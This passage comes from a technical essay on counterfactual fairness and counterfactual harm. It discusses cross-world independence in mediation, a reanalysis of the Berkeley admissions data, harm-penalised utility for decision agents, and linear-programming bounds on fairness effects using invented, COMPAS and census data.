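The data must also include people with X = x1 at each value of W that matters. If there are measured confounders, the conditions must hold among people with the same confounder values.

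Randomising X secures conditions 1 and 2. Condition 3 rules out ordinary confounding between the mediator and the outcome. Condition 4 is cross-world independence. To see what it does, write the nested outcome as

P(Y_{x1, W_{x0}} = 1) = Σ_w P(Y_{x1,w} = 1 | W_{x0} = w) × P(W_{x0} = w)

Condition 4 lets the analyst drop "W_{x0} = w" from the first factor, and the other conditions let the analyst write the remaining terms as observed frequencies. The V and R example meets the first three conditions but not the fourth, because V determines both which department a woman chooses and which department would admit her if she were a man.

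Whether a causal graph implies condition 4 depends on which causal model the graph represents. In Pearl's models, each equation usually has its own independent background factors. If the only arrows are X → W, W → Y and X → Y, these models imply all four conditions. In 1986, the epidemiologist James Robins proposed a weaker model that uses the same graph but whose assumptions each concern only one world at a time. It implies only the first three conditions. *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects* (Robins and Richardson, 2010) compares these models with others. If an analyst doesn't say which model the graph represents, readers can't tell from the graph whether the direct effect is identifiable.

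Hidden confounding of the mediator and the outcome breaks condition 3. Suppose the women who apply to physics are better prepared than the men who do, but preparation is not recorded. The men's admission rate then understates the share of these women who would have been admitted if the committee had treated them as men.

The formula also fails when the graph contains what Wu and colleagues call a kite. In a kite, X affects a variable L, which affects Y along one path that the analyst wants to count and another that the analyst does not. Suppose sex influences which subjects people study at school, and these subjects influence both their choice of department and their chance of admission. The nested outcome then uses the subjects a person would have studied as a woman to determine the department, and the subjects the same person would have studied as a man to determine the admission decision.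 This depends on the joint distribution of L_{x0} and L_{x1}, the same kind of pairing that made the salary example unidentifiable. Recording L does not help, even if all background factors are independent.

An analyst who judges all the paths through L to be fair avoids the problem, because the same value of L then applies along all of them. This judgement is justified only if the paths really are morally alike. An earlier proposal was to delete paths from the graph until the effect becomes identifiable, which Nabi and Shpitser criticise as "redefining success". They suggest measuring the hidden variables or targeting a larger, identifiable set of paths, though targeting the larger set limits discrimination only if the effects along its paths have the same sign. Otherwise analysts can calculate bounds, which *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025) derives without assuming cross-world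 independence.

### Can cross-world independence be justified?

Condition 4 concerns how W_{x0} and Y_{x1,w} are related in the same person, and no one can observe both. Andrews and Didelez conclude that the condition is impossible to verify, even in principle, without other assumptions that are just as problematic. Robins and Sander Greenland had noted that checking it would take a crossover trial with no carryover, in which researchers observe someone under one treatment, return everything to its earlier state, and then observe them under the other. This is rarely possible in medicine, and it is impossible when the treatment is a university applicant's sex.

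One defence is that people can judge the assumption without testing it. Cross-world independence holds if no background factor influences both W and Y, even under different circumstances, and there is no variable like L. In the V and R example, V never influences both W and Y in the same world, but an expert who listed everything that affects women's choices and everything that affects men's admission would find V on both lists.

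Andrews and Didelez recommend this kind of reasoning and illustrate it with knee surgery. Suppose a gene makes people walk more slowly if they don't have surgery and worsens their scarring if they do. The gene then links walking speed without surgery to quality of life with surgery, even without ordinary confounding. They simulated 327,680 versions of this example. For a yes-or-no measure of quality of life, the mediation formula's error was at most about 4 percentage points, but in the worst case this was almost 70% of the effect. For a continuous score, the error reached about three times the standard deviation of the score's random variation.

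So the assumption can fail badly in a plausible case, and only expert judgement can guard against this. Biologists may know enough about knees to make that judgement. For university admissions, it is harder to believe that nothing influences both where people apply and whether they get in.

Another response is to redefine the treatment so that an experiment can measure the effect. Nabi and Shpitser give the example of smoking, which exposes people to both smoke and nicotine. If smoke causes lung cancer and nicotine affects health in other ways, the nested outcome describes a single world in which a person gets nicotine but no smoke, as with a nicotine patch.

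Pearl imagined a similar experiment for Berkeley, like the speeding-ticket audit with recoloured cars, in which women keep their choice of department but change the sex stated on the application form. This would distinguish the two models in the V and R example, since all the women would get in under Model A and none under Model B. But the experiment measures the effect of the sex stated on the form, which is the whole direct effect only if the committee has no other way to tell an applicant's sex. Researchers also cannot do it with old records, or for a path that runs through a person's life, such as marital status.

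*Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026) notes that identifying effects defined by splitting the treatment does not require cross-world independence, but does require conditions of its own. Andrews and Didelez find these definitions useful but warn that they change the question.

### The Berkeley data reanalysed

Peter Bickel and colleagues analysed the Berkeley data in 1975 and found no pattern of discrimination by the admissions committees. They compared men and women within each department, which is appropriate only if no hidden factor affects both department choice and admission. The statistician William Kruskal objected at the time that there might be such a factor, for example an applicant's state of residence. Most later work on fairness ignored his objection, but Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues took it up in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions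 data* (2025).

They tested three hypotheses, each of which is a way of saying that the committees did not discriminate:

- **Graphical:** there is no arrow from sex to admission.
- **Interventional:** if everyone had to apply to a given department, men and women would have the same admission rate there.
- **Counterfactual:** no applicant to any department would have had a different result if only their sex had been different.

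The graphical and counterfactual hypotheses are equivalent, and both imply the interventional one. The reverse does not hold, because opposite biases can cancel out, as in the reversal model of the two coins.

If there is no hidden confounding, all three hypotheses imply that men and women have equal admission rates within each department. Unequal rates would therefore show discrimination, but equal rates would not rule it out.

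Bhadane and colleagues then allowed an unmeasured common cause of department choice and admission, such as skill in a particular subject. They still assumed that nothing confounds sex with either variable and that the data are free of selection bias. Equal rates within departments are no longer the right test, because the men and women who apply to a department may differ in skill. The hypotheses now imply only that, for every department d,

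P(applied to d and admitted | men) + P(applied to d and rejected | women) ≤ 1

and the same with men and women exchanged. To see why, suppose sex has no direct effect. The men who applied to d and got in are among the people d would admit, and the women who applied and did not are among those it would reject. Since sex is unrelated to the background factors, the two shares cannot total more than 1.

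All three hypotheses lead to exactly these inequalities, so we cannot use observational data to tell them apart. A test of the natural direct effect would be weaker, because bias towards men in one department can cancel bias towards women in another.

Bhadane and colleagues applied the test to Berkeley's six largest departments. They drew a million sets of probabilities consistent with the data, and none violated the inequalities. They concluded that fairness is "undecidable" from these data, since models with and without discrimination fit equally well.

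This result is much weaker than a finding of no discrimination. A department can violate the inequality only if the share of all men who applied to it and the share of all women who applied to it add up to more than 1. If a sixth of each sex had applied to each of the six departments, a department could have admitted every man who applied and rejected every woman without violating the inequality, because the two shares would have added up to only 1/3.

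## Counterfactual harm and the same gap in the data

Judging whether an action harmed someone raises the same difficulty as judging whether a decision was fair. Under the counterfactual comparative account, the most widely accepted definition of harm, an action harms someone if they would have been better off, on balance, had the agent not performed it, and benefits them if they would have been worse off. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) turns this account into a formula that an AI system could use when choosing between treatments or investments. The formula depends on how the same person would fare under two incompatible actions, so outcome data usually cannot determine its value.

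### The formula

"If the agent had not acted" can mean several things, so Richens and colleagues compare the action with a default action, such as giving no treatment. Let X be the agent's action, d the default action and Y the outcome. The person's utility, v(x, y), is a number that measures how well off they are after action x and outcome y. If the agent takes action x and the outcome is y, the harm is

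h(x, y) = Σ_y* P(Y_d = y* | X = x, Y = y) × max{0, v(d, y*) − v(x, y)}

The sum covers every outcome y* the person might have had under the default action. Each outcome contributes how much more utility the person would have had, multiplied by the outcome's probability given what actually happened. Taking the maximum with zero leaves out the cases where the person would have been no better off. The formula for benefit swaps the two utilities. To predict the harm before acting, the agent averages h(x, y) over the possible outcomes of action x. It can also condition on features that the action does not affect, such as a patient's medical history.

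Harm and benefit together account for the whole difference in expected utility between the action and the default:

expected benefit − expected harm = expected utility of x − expected utility of d

This follows because max{0, c} − max{0, −c} = c for any number c. An agent that maximises expected utility is therefore indifferent to harm, in the sense that it will accept one more unit of harm for one more unit of benefit. Richens and colleagues propose that agents should instead maximise a harm-penalised utility:

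v(x, y) − λh(x, y)

The number λ measures how averse the agent is to causing harm. An agent with λ = 2, for example, accepts an extra unit of harm only in return for at least three extra units of benefit.

Harm aversion differs from ordinary risk aversion. Suppose an AI assistant manages a customer's $80 investment, which has an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. The assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10 to the return, or cancel the investment and give back the $80. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the trade, however much weight it gives to variance, because the trade leaves the customer's existing risk unchanged. It changes the size of the investment or cancels it instead. A sufficiently harm-averse assistant makes the trade, because it leaves the customer $10 better off whatever the market does.

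Harm is easy to calculate here because market prices show what the original investment would have returned, much as the coin in the $10,000 bet shows what a different guess would have won. We have no similar record of how a patient would have fared under a different treatment.

### Two treatments with the same survival rate

The main example in the paper is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and leaves the other 40% as they were. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Richens and colleagues model this with three independent background factors:

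- **Robustness:** half of patients would recover without treatment.
- **Resistance:** Treatment 1 has no effect on 40% of patients.
- **Allergy:** Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients.

Patients die under Treatment 1 only if they are resistant and not robust, so the survival rate is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Under Treatment 2, everyone without the allergy survives, and the survival rate is also 0.8.

If the default action is no treatment, and utility is 1 for survival and 0 for death, the expected harm of a treatment is P(Y_0 = 1, Y_x = 0), the share of patients who would die with it but live without it. Treatment 1 harms nobody because every robust patient survives it. Treatment 2 kills the robust patients who are allergic, or 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 of all patients.

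| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survival rate | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Expected benefit | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Expected harm | 0 | 0.1 |
| Expected harm-penalised utility | 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.1λ |

Both treatments raise survival from 0.5 to 0.8, so benefit minus harm is 0.3 for each. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour Treatment 1, and an agent with any λ above zero would do the same.

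The figure of 0.1 depends on the assumption that robustness and allergy are independent. If the only allergic patients were people who would have died of the disease anyway, Treatment 2 would harm nobody. The zero for Treatment 1 also depends on more than observed outcomes, because saying that the treatment has no effect on 40% of patients is a claim about what would have happened to those same patients without it. A trial of either treatment would show only that 50% of untreated patients and 80% of treated patients survived.

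### Harm measured against a default utility

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default utility instead of a default action. On their definition, an action harms someone if the person's utility is below the default and the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one. Their test for causation lets the analyst hold some facts fixed while changing the action. Suppose a man dies of a heart attack just before being hit by a cannonball that would have killed him. He would have died anyway, so the simple comparative account implies that the heart attack did him no harm. But the cannonball did not in fact kill him. If the analyst holds that fact fixed, the man would have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack harmed him.

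Using this definition, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) calculate in *Quantifying Harm* that Treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and Treatment 2 harms 20%. The 16% are patients who die under Treatment 1 but would have lived under Treatment 2 (0.2 × 0.8). The 20% are all the patients whom Treatment 2 kills, including those who would have died without it. Richens and colleagues object that people usually call a medicine harmful if it is worse than no treatment, and less effective if it merely helps less than another medicine would have.

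Beckers and colleagues also start from a causal model with known structural equations, so their definition does not avoid the problem of identifying harm. The 16% figure, for example, depends on the assumption that patients who resist Treatment 1 are no more likely than others to be allergic to Treatment 2.

### Equal outcome statistics, different harm

Richens and colleagues show how to build environments with identical outcome statistics but different amounts of harm. They start from a model in which each patient's outcomes under different actions are independent. Such a model can reproduce any set of outcome rates. They then move a small probability φ between groups of patients without changing any of these rates.

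For Treatment 2, the construction divides patients into four groups. It adds φ to each of the two groups whose outcome the treatment does not change and subtracts φ from each of the other two.

| Without treatment | With Treatment 2 | φ = −0.1 | φ = 0 | φ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dies | Lives | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Lives | Dies | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Lives | Lives | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Dies | Dies | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

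In all three models, half of patients survive without treatment and 80% survive with it. The second row gives the harm, which falls from 0.2 to 0. With φ = 0.1, the treatment saves 30% of patients and kills nobody, as Treatment 1 does. The two treatments in the original example are therefore two models of the same trial data.

Richens and colleagues use this construction to prove a theorem about what they call factual objectives. A factual objective scores each combination of action and outcome, and the agent picks the action with the highest average score. Expected utility and rewards learned from users' feedback are both examples. They call an action strictly harmful if some other action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. They prove that for every factual objective, there is some environment in which an agent that maximises it may take a strictly harmful action,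 even after retraining in that environment. The theorem applies whenever the outcome matters enough to the person that no action's worst result is at least as good as another action's best.

To prove this, suppose an agent has to choose between two treatments with equal expected utility. The first treatment does more harm in environment A, and the second does more harm in environment B. The outcome statistics are the same in both environments, so the average scores are too, and whichever treatment the agent picks is strictly harmful in one of them. A designer could try to prevent this by scoring deaths under Treatment 2 worse than deaths under Treatment 1. That would work in the original example, but it would backfire in an environment where Treatment 1 instead killed people who would otherwise have lived.

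The proof requires the agent to choose between actions other than the default. An objective that always favored the default would never lead to a strictly harmful action, because an action does no harm compared with itself, but the agent would never improve on the default either. The theorem also shows only that a bad environment exists, not how likely an agent is to end up in one.

Richens and colleagues conclude that safe agents need to reason about counterfactuals. They prove that maximising harm-penalised utility never leads to a strictly harmful action in any environment, but the proof assumes that the agent calculates harm from the true SCM. An agent that had to learn its SCM from actions and outcomes would get the same data in environments A and B, so it would have no basis for choosing differently in the two. Its choice would therefore be strictly harmful in one of them, as would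 that of an agent with a factual objective. To do better, it would need other information, such as knowledge of how the drugs work. Richens and colleagues accept that nobody is likely to know the true SCM in a complex domain, and suggest replacing the harm with an upper bound calculated from outcome data.

Their own application relies on an assumption that the trial data cannot test. They took a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, which other researchers had fitted to data from randomised trials, and looked for the best daily dose. The average improvement in symptoms was greatest at 19.3 mg. A somewhat lower dose reduced the expected harm by 90% and the average improvement by only 2%. This calculation assumes that a noise term in each patient's response is the same at every dose, including zero, so it cancels out in comparisons between doses. If the noise took a new, independent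 value at each dose, the trial results would look the same but the expected harm would be greater. De Lara's two models of Alice's health score differ in the same kind of assumption.

### How the two quantities compare

Assessing counterfactual fairness or counterfactual harm involves using what happened to a person as evidence about what would have happened to them in other circumstances. As in the salary example, assessing fairness requires the joint distribution of W_x and W_x′, where W stands for recorded features that the protected attribute affects. To assess harm, an analyst selects people by their outcome after action x and asks what their outcome would have been under the default action d, which requires the joint distribution of Y_x and Y_d.

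| | Counterfactual fairness | Counterfactual harm |
|---|---|---|
| What the analyst changes | Protected attribute | Agent's action |
| Evidence about the person | Features the attribute affects | Outcome of the action |
| Joint distribution needed | W_x and W_x′ | Y_x and Y_d |
| Result if the analyst ignores this evidence | Identifiable if there is no hidden confounding | Still not identifiable, with rare exceptions |

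The last row shows the main mathematical difference. Without the outcome as evidence, the 2017 definition of fairness only compares group averages, which ordinary records can supply if there is no hidden confounding. But leaving out the outcome does not make harm identifiable. The expected harm before the agent acts is the average of max{0, v(d, Y_d) − v(x, Y_x)}. The maximum applies to each person separately, so the analyst has to know which people lose before leaving out those who gain.

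Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) show in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* that when a utility depends on all of a person's potential outcomes, its expected value is identifiable if and only if the utility can be written as a sum of terms that each involve only one potential outcome. Benefit minus harm can be written this way, but harm alone cannot.

The expected harm of the treatment is 0 in one coin model and 0.5 in the other. But if X is an applicant's sex and Y is a hiring decision, with no other features recorded, the decisions are counterfactually fair on the average reading in both models.

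Richens and colleagues note that the fairness formula, unlike their own, does not involve the joint distribution of the actual and counterfactual predictions. They are right, but the joint distribution of the features raises the same difficulty whenever the attribute affects any feature in the formula. The individual reading of fairness is even closer to harm, because it requires every person to get the same decision under both attribute values. This requirement is met in the no-effect coin model but not in the reversal model.

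Harm is identifiable in a few special cases. If a disease kills every untreated patient, treatment cannot cause a death that would not have happened without it, so the expected harm is zero whatever the structural equations are. The construction with φ fails here because it requires uncertain outcomes under both actions.

### What experiments can settle

An experimenter can often randomise an agent's action, whether the agent is a doctor or a piece of software. This leaves only mechanism uncertainty.

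Nobody can randomise race, so a fairness auditor usually has to deal with graph uncertainty and hidden confounding as well. Methods from fairness research for handling mechanism uncertainty apply directly to measuring harm. Methods for handling hidden confounding matter less when a trial is possible, but they still matter when the only data come from ordinary practice, as with the invented hospital's records.

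*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies systems that give a human expert a shortlist of possible answers, such as diagnoses, and require the expert to choose from it. Such a system does harm when an expert who would have been right alone gets the answer wrong with the shortlist. Testing the system on people can cause such harm, so Straitouri and colleagues instead observe experts working alone and ask how the same experts would have done with the shortlist.

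The reversal makes data collection safer, but the average harm is still a cross-world quantity, the share of cases in which the expert would be right alone and wrong with the shortlist. Part of it is easy to work out because the rules of the system are known. If the shortlist leaves out the correct answer, the expert is certain to be wrong. The uncertain part comes from cases where the correct answer is on the list but the expert might be distracted from it.

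Simulations offer another way to observe both outcomes. Richens and colleagues point out that whoever runs a simulation knows its background factors, and can therefore run it again with the same factors and a different action. The result is exact for the simulated person, but it is informative about real people only if the simulation pairs their outcomes correctly, which outcome data cannot confirm.

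### What it means to be of another race

Some critics doubt that fairness counterfactuals have a clear meaning. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann argues that counterfactual causal models are the wrong way to detect discrimination. In her view, race is not a trait that people simply have, like a skin tone, so it makes little sense to ask what would change if someone's race were switched.

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, develop this objection by comparing three views of race. Biological essentialists think that races are natural kinds with inherited features. A model could in principle change such a feature separately from others, but Kasirzadeh and Smart reject essentialism as scientifically outdated. Sceptics think that races do not exist, which leaves nothing to change. Social constructivists think that history and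 power relations created racial categories, and that a person's race is partly their position in a social hierarchy. Kasirzadeh and Smart argue that race in this sense can't be varied separately from the social arrangements that give it meaning. They conclude that counterfactual fairness may depend on the biological view.

Like Rho and colleagues, they describe counterfactual fairness as keeping everything else about a person the same. But on the correct reading, the features that race affects change too. This makes their question harder to answer, because someone has to say which features would have been different and by how much. The three versions of Greg, the white student an auditor might compare with Jamal, show how much people could disagree about this.

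Kusner and colleagues answered an earlier form of the objection by saying that researchers can intervene on something narrower, such as how others perceive a person's race. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that there is no agreed account of what people perceive as race. Their reply seems too strong as a general objection. An experimenter who changes the sex stated on an application form knows exactly what has changed, even without a theory of sex or gender. The objection has more force against comparisons that run through a person's whole life, which counterfactual fairness needs when the features include school grades and work history.

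### Choosing the default action

"If the doctor had given no treatment" is much clearer, because it describes something the doctor could have done. The dispute is over which alternative should count as the default.

Suppose a patient with the disease from the earlier example gets no treatment and dies. The harm of this same omission depends on the natural default. If a passing stranger failed to treat the patient, the default is no treatment, and the harm is zero. If guidelines required a doctor to give Treatment 1, that treatment is the default. A patient who died untreated was not robust and would have survived with Treatment 1 unless resistant to it, so the harm is 0.6.

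Richens and colleagues give no general method for choosing the default. They regard it as part of the question, just as the effect of a treatment depends on what it is compared with. Beckers and colleagues object with the example of a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug, to which the patient has a rare and terrible reaction. If the guidelines set the default, the doctor did no harm because prescribing the drug was the default action, yet the drug clearly harmed the patient. Richens and colleagues reply that someone who asks whether the drug was harmful wants to compare it with no treatment, whatever the doctor was supposed to do.

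This reply deals with the example, but it leaves the analyst free to pick a different default for each question. Beckers and colleagues' default utility leaves similar freedom. In their example, a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters can expect tips, but not in countries where they can't. They count this flexibility as an advantage because it shows exactly what two people disagree about when they disagree about harm.

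A changing default can also produce inconsistent decisions. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, invent three options for patients with latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet made them ill:

- **No treatment:** 1/6 of patients die and 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis.
- **Strong antibiotics:** 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis and 1/2 recover with side effects.
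- **Weak antibiotics:** 5/6 develop a less resistant form and 1/6 recover without side effects.

They rank the outcomes from worst to best as death, extensive resistance, lesser resistance, latent infection, recovery with side effects and recovery without them. Suppose each patient's outcomes under the three options are independent. Strong antibiotics then leave 58% of patients better off than no treatment would and 42% worse off. Weak antibiotics likewise leave 58% better off than strong ones would and 42% worse off. A hospital that changed treatments whenever the change helped more patients than it harmed would therefore move from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones. Yet weak antibiotics leave 69% of patients worse off than no treatment would.

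Sawant and Stensrud take this as a reason to give up the counterfactual definition. Koch and colleagues defend utilities that depend on counterfactuals. They prove that preferences based on such utilities satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, provided that the preferences cover complete sets of potential outcomes. Preferences can form cycles when the comparison changes with the available options, as it does when each new treatment becomes the default for the next.

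Using the same default for every comparison would prevent the cycle, because each treatment would then have a single harm score. In the tuberculosis example, however, the default would always be the least harmful treatment, with a score of zero. A hospital that minimised harm and ignored benefit would therefore keep whichever treatment it had chosen as the default.

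## Bounds on fairness and on harm

Data may narrow down a quantity without determining it exactly. Partial identification means finding the range of values that a quantity takes across all models that fit the assumptions and the data. In the two-coin trial, for example, the treatment harms between none and half of the patients. A range is sometimes enough for a decision. If the range for an unfair effect excludes zero, the decisions are unfair whichever of these models is true. If the whole range lies close to zero, any unfairness is small.

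### Response functions

There are infinitely many models to search, because the background factors could be anything and the equations could take any form. Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl found a way around this in 1994. If every variable has finitely many values, the background factors matter only through how they make each variable respond to its direct causes, and there are finitely many possible responses. If X is a treatment and Y is survival, there are four types of patient:

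| Type | Without treatment | With treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Doomed | Dies | Dies |
| Saved | Dies | Lives |
| Killed | Lives | Dies |
| Safe | Lives | Lives |

Each row is a response function. In a randomised trial, the only relevant feature of a model is the share of the population it assigns to each type. The analyst can therefore treat the four shares as unknowns, write down the constraints the data place on them, and look for the smallest and largest values of the target that those constraints allow.

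In the two-coin trial, half the patients survive without treatment, so the killed and the safe together make up half the population. Half survive with treatment, so the saved and the safe together also make up half. If h is the share killed, the share saved must also be h, and the safe and the doomed must each make up 1/2 − h. No share can be negative, so h lies between 0 and 1/2, and every value in that range fits the data equally well.

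This is a linear programming problem because both the target and the constraints are sums of the unknowns, and computers can solve it efficiently. The resulting bounds are tight, so nobody can narrow them without more data or stronger assumptions.

However, the number of response functions grows very quickly with the number of causes. A yes-or-no variable has 16 if it has two yes-or-no causes, and more than four billion if it has five. Wu and colleagues, who use this method in *PC-Fairness*, point out that an analyst needs response functions only for the variables that make the target unidentifiable, such as those that share a hidden common cause. The analyst also has to divide continuous variables into ranges first, and most of the studies below reduced every variable to two values.

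### Bounding counterfactual fairness

*Counterfactual Fairness: Unidentification, Bound and Algorithm* (Wu, Zhang and Wu, 2019) uses a simpler method than response functions and assumes a known graph with no hidden confounding.

Suppose a lender approves 80% of applicants with a high credit score and 30% of those with a low one, regardless of sex. For a man with a high score, we know from the lender's rule what his chance of approval would have been as a woman with either score, but we don't know which score he would have had. Wu, Zhang and Wu bound that chance by the lowest and highest approval rates over all possible scores. His chance as a woman would therefore have been between 30% and 80%, and the effect of changing his sex is between −50 and 0 percentage points.

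They tested these bounds on 100,000 records from an invented model, for which they could calculate the true effects. The bounds contained the true effect in all four groups of people they examined. The intervals were between 0.23 and 0.29 wide, and three of the four excluded zero.

They also used the bounds to repair unfair classifiers. Their algorithm takes the output of any classifier and changes some decisions at random, with probabilities that depend on the person's features. It finds these probabilities by solving another linear programming problem, which minimizes errors while keeping both bounds on the unfair effect within 0.05 of zero.

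The invented model allowed a direct test of Kusner and colleagues' methods. The Level 3 method, which assumes that the attribute adds a fixed amount to each feature, failed because the true model was not additive. With logistic regression, it rejected everyone in one group but would have accepted all of them if their protected attribute had been different. The repaired classifier kept the true effect below 0.05 in every group. It was 62.5% accurate, compared with 59.7% for Level 3 and 56.6% for Level 1, which ignores every feature that the attribute affects.

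On census records, the repair lowered the accuracy of logistic regression from 77.2% to 69.5%, and Level 1 lowered it to 66.9%. Using the features that sex affects therefore recovered only a quarter of the accuracy that Level 1 lost. The repair's guarantee depends on the graph, which an algorithm inferred from the same records.

### Tighter bounds and path-specific effects

The lender's bounds can be narrowed without any new assumptions. Suppose 90% of women and 50% of men have high scores. Without confounding, 90% of the men would have had high scores if they had been women, and 10% would have had low ones. Even if all of that 10% now have high scores, they make up only a fifth of the high-scoring men. If the high-scoring men had been women, their average approval rate would therefore have been at least 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30% = 70%, so the effect is now between −10 and 0 points.

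Response functions take account of all such constraints automatically. Wu and colleagues compared the two methods on data from an invented model without hidden confounding:

| Group | True effect | Wu, Zhang and Wu | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.344 | 0.088 to 0.505 | 0.088 to 0.505 |
| 2 | −0.056 | −0.438 to −0.021 | −0.078 to −0.021 |
| 3 | 0.232 | −0.119 to 0.298 | 0.128 to 0.285 |
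| 4 | 0.080 | −0.210 to 0.207 | 0.011 to 0.150 |

The newer bounds exclude zero in all four groups, while the older ones do so in only two. In the second group, the newer bounds also support a finding of fairness if one tolerates effects of up to 0.1. On the census records, the newer intervals are between 0.04 and 0.27 wide and exclude zero in five of eight groups, compared with four for the older method.

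Response functions can also bound path-specific effects when the graph contains a kite, a pattern that makes the mediation formula fail. In the invented model, an earlier method bounded one such effect between −0.261 and 0.266. Wu and colleagues narrowed the bounds to 0.177 and 0.184, and the true value was 0.179.

These results assume no hidden confounding. When Wu and colleagues added a hidden common cause to the invented model, the intervals for all four groups had a width of exactly 1 and included zero. In the first group, the effect could have been anything from −0.455 to 0.545. Since the group's actual approval rate is known, a width of 1 means that the records are consistent with any counterfactual rate from 0% to 100%.

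### Fairness constraints in a learning agent

An agent that acts repeatedly has to choose even when the data leave a question open. *Achieving Counterfactual Fairness for Causal Bandit* (Huang, Zhang and Wu, 2021) studies an agent that learns by trial and error what to recommend to each user. The agent is fair if a user's expected reward would change by no more than a chosen limit had the user's sex been different. In each round, the agent estimates this change for every available policy, adds a margin for sampling error, and considers only the policies whose total stays within the limit.

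In a simulated email advertising campaign with 5,000 rounds and a fairness limit of 0.1 on a reward scale of roughly 0 to 1, three learning algorithms without the constraint made between 3,030 and 3,473 unfair recommendations, while the constrained agent made none. The constrained agent's total shortfall in reward against the best policy was 392, compared with 314 when the limit was loosened to 0.5.

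Huang and colleagues derive bounds for cases where the effect is unidentifiable, again by taking the best and worst values of the features that sex affects. But their published algorithm uses the formula for the identifiable case, so the experiments do not show how well an agent would learn if it had to rely on the bounds. Wide bounds could leave the agent with no permissible policy. In their theory, they avoid this problem by assuming that at least one policy is known to be fair in every round.

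### Sampling models of COMPAS

Rho and colleagues allow for hidden confounding and, in principle, an unknown graph. They first use a causal discovery algorithm to infer possible graphs from statistical patterns in the data, and discard those that contradict background knowledge. For each remaining graph, they draw thousands of models at random, favouring those that fit the data, and calculate the target in each. They pool the results and report the middle 95%.

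They can do this because a limited number of background types can represent any model. If hidden causes link four yes-or-no variables, for example, each hidden cause needs only 17 possible values.

Rho and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS scores, counting a score above 5 out of 10 as high. Their results were most precise for race. Black defendants were about 25 percentage points more likely than others to get a high score, and the researchers attribute the whole gap to hidden common causes of race and the score, with an interval from 23 to 28 points. They conclude that COMPAS is counterfactually fair with respect to race.

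Both findings follow from the graph. It contains no path from race to the score, so the effect of race must be zero and the spurious part must equal the observed gap. That gap is identifiable, so the interval reflects only sampling error. Nabi and Shpitser had used a graph of COMPAS data in which race influenced prior convictions. Rho and colleagues suggest that a defendant's zip code could be one of the hidden common causes, but an auditor could just as well treat it as a consequence of race, and part of the gap would then be an effect of race. Rho and colleagues used one graph for each protected attribute, so the interval does not reflect uncertainty about which graph is right.

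The results for age and sex were less precise:

- **Age, direct effect:** If the algorithm had treated defendants over 30 as younger, their chance of a high score would have been between 3 and 45 points higher. The corresponding interval for treating younger defendants as older was −24 to 0.1 points, which just includes zero.
- **Sex, by the 2017 definition:** Women charged with a misdemeanour who had at most two prior offences would have been between 8 and 47 points more likely to get a high score as men. Women charged with a felony who had more than two would have been between 2 and 41 points less likely. The intervals for the other two groups of women included zero.

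These intervals depend on a prior distribution that Rho and colleagues have to choose, so they are not worst-case bounds. The prior assigns each model a probability before the data are seen. Where the data cannot distinguish between models, the prior alone determines how often each one is drawn. In the two-coin trial, suppose the prior makes every share of patients harmed from 0 to 1/2 equally likely. The middle 95% would then run from 0.0125 to 0.4875. This interval excludes zero even though the no-effect model fits the data perfectly, and a larger trial would not change it.

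Rho and colleagues suggest taking the smallest and largest sampled values to approximate the worst case. Until someone does this for the COMPAS results, an interval that excludes zero is weaker evidence of unfairness than such an interval from Wu and colleagues' method.

### When the graph is only partly known

Observational data usually fit several graphs, as with X → Z → Y and Y → Z → X. *Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Causal Graphs* (Su, Tan and colleagues, 2026) calculates bounds that hold for every graph in such a set. The bounds depend only on which features the protected attribute affects, so it is enough to sort the features by whether the attribute affects them in every graph, some graphs or none. This requires only the part of the graph around the attribute and some statistical tests. Checking each graph separately would take too long, because the number of graphs grows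 very quickly with the number of variables.

The algorithm then calculates bounds for each possible set of affected features. With three doubtful features, for instance, there are eight sets. The repair step requires the classifier to stay within the limit for every set.

In an invented model with 20 variables, the bounds contained the true effect in all four groups, but only one interval excluded zero. On COMPAS data, the repair reduced measured unfairness with respect to race from 0.232 to 0.048, but accuracy fell from 68.3% to 65.2%. On census records, it reduced measured unfairness with respect to sex from 0.193 to 0.043, and accuracy fell from 78.7% to 75.3%.

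The figures for real data are less informative than they look. Nobody knows the true graph for these datasets, so Su and colleagues picked one at random from the set their discovery algorithm produced and measured unfairness as if it were correct. This tests whether the method handles uncertainty within the set, but it cannot show whether the set itself is wrong. The set would be wrong if, for example, a hidden common cause had produced some of the statistical patterns in the data.

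All the methods allow for mechanism uncertainty but differ in what else they allow for. The last two columns refer to effects on groups that share particular features. The intervals come from different data, so their widths are only roughly comparable.

| Method | Hidden confounding | Graph uncertainty | Width of intervals | Intervals excluding zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu, Zhang and Wu, invented data | No | No | 0.23–0.29 | 3 of 4 |
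| Wu and colleagues, invented data | No | No | 0.06–0.42 | 4 of 4 |
| Wu and colleagues, invented data with a hidden cause | Yes | No | 1 | 0 of 4 |
| Huang and colleagues | No | No | None reported | None reported |
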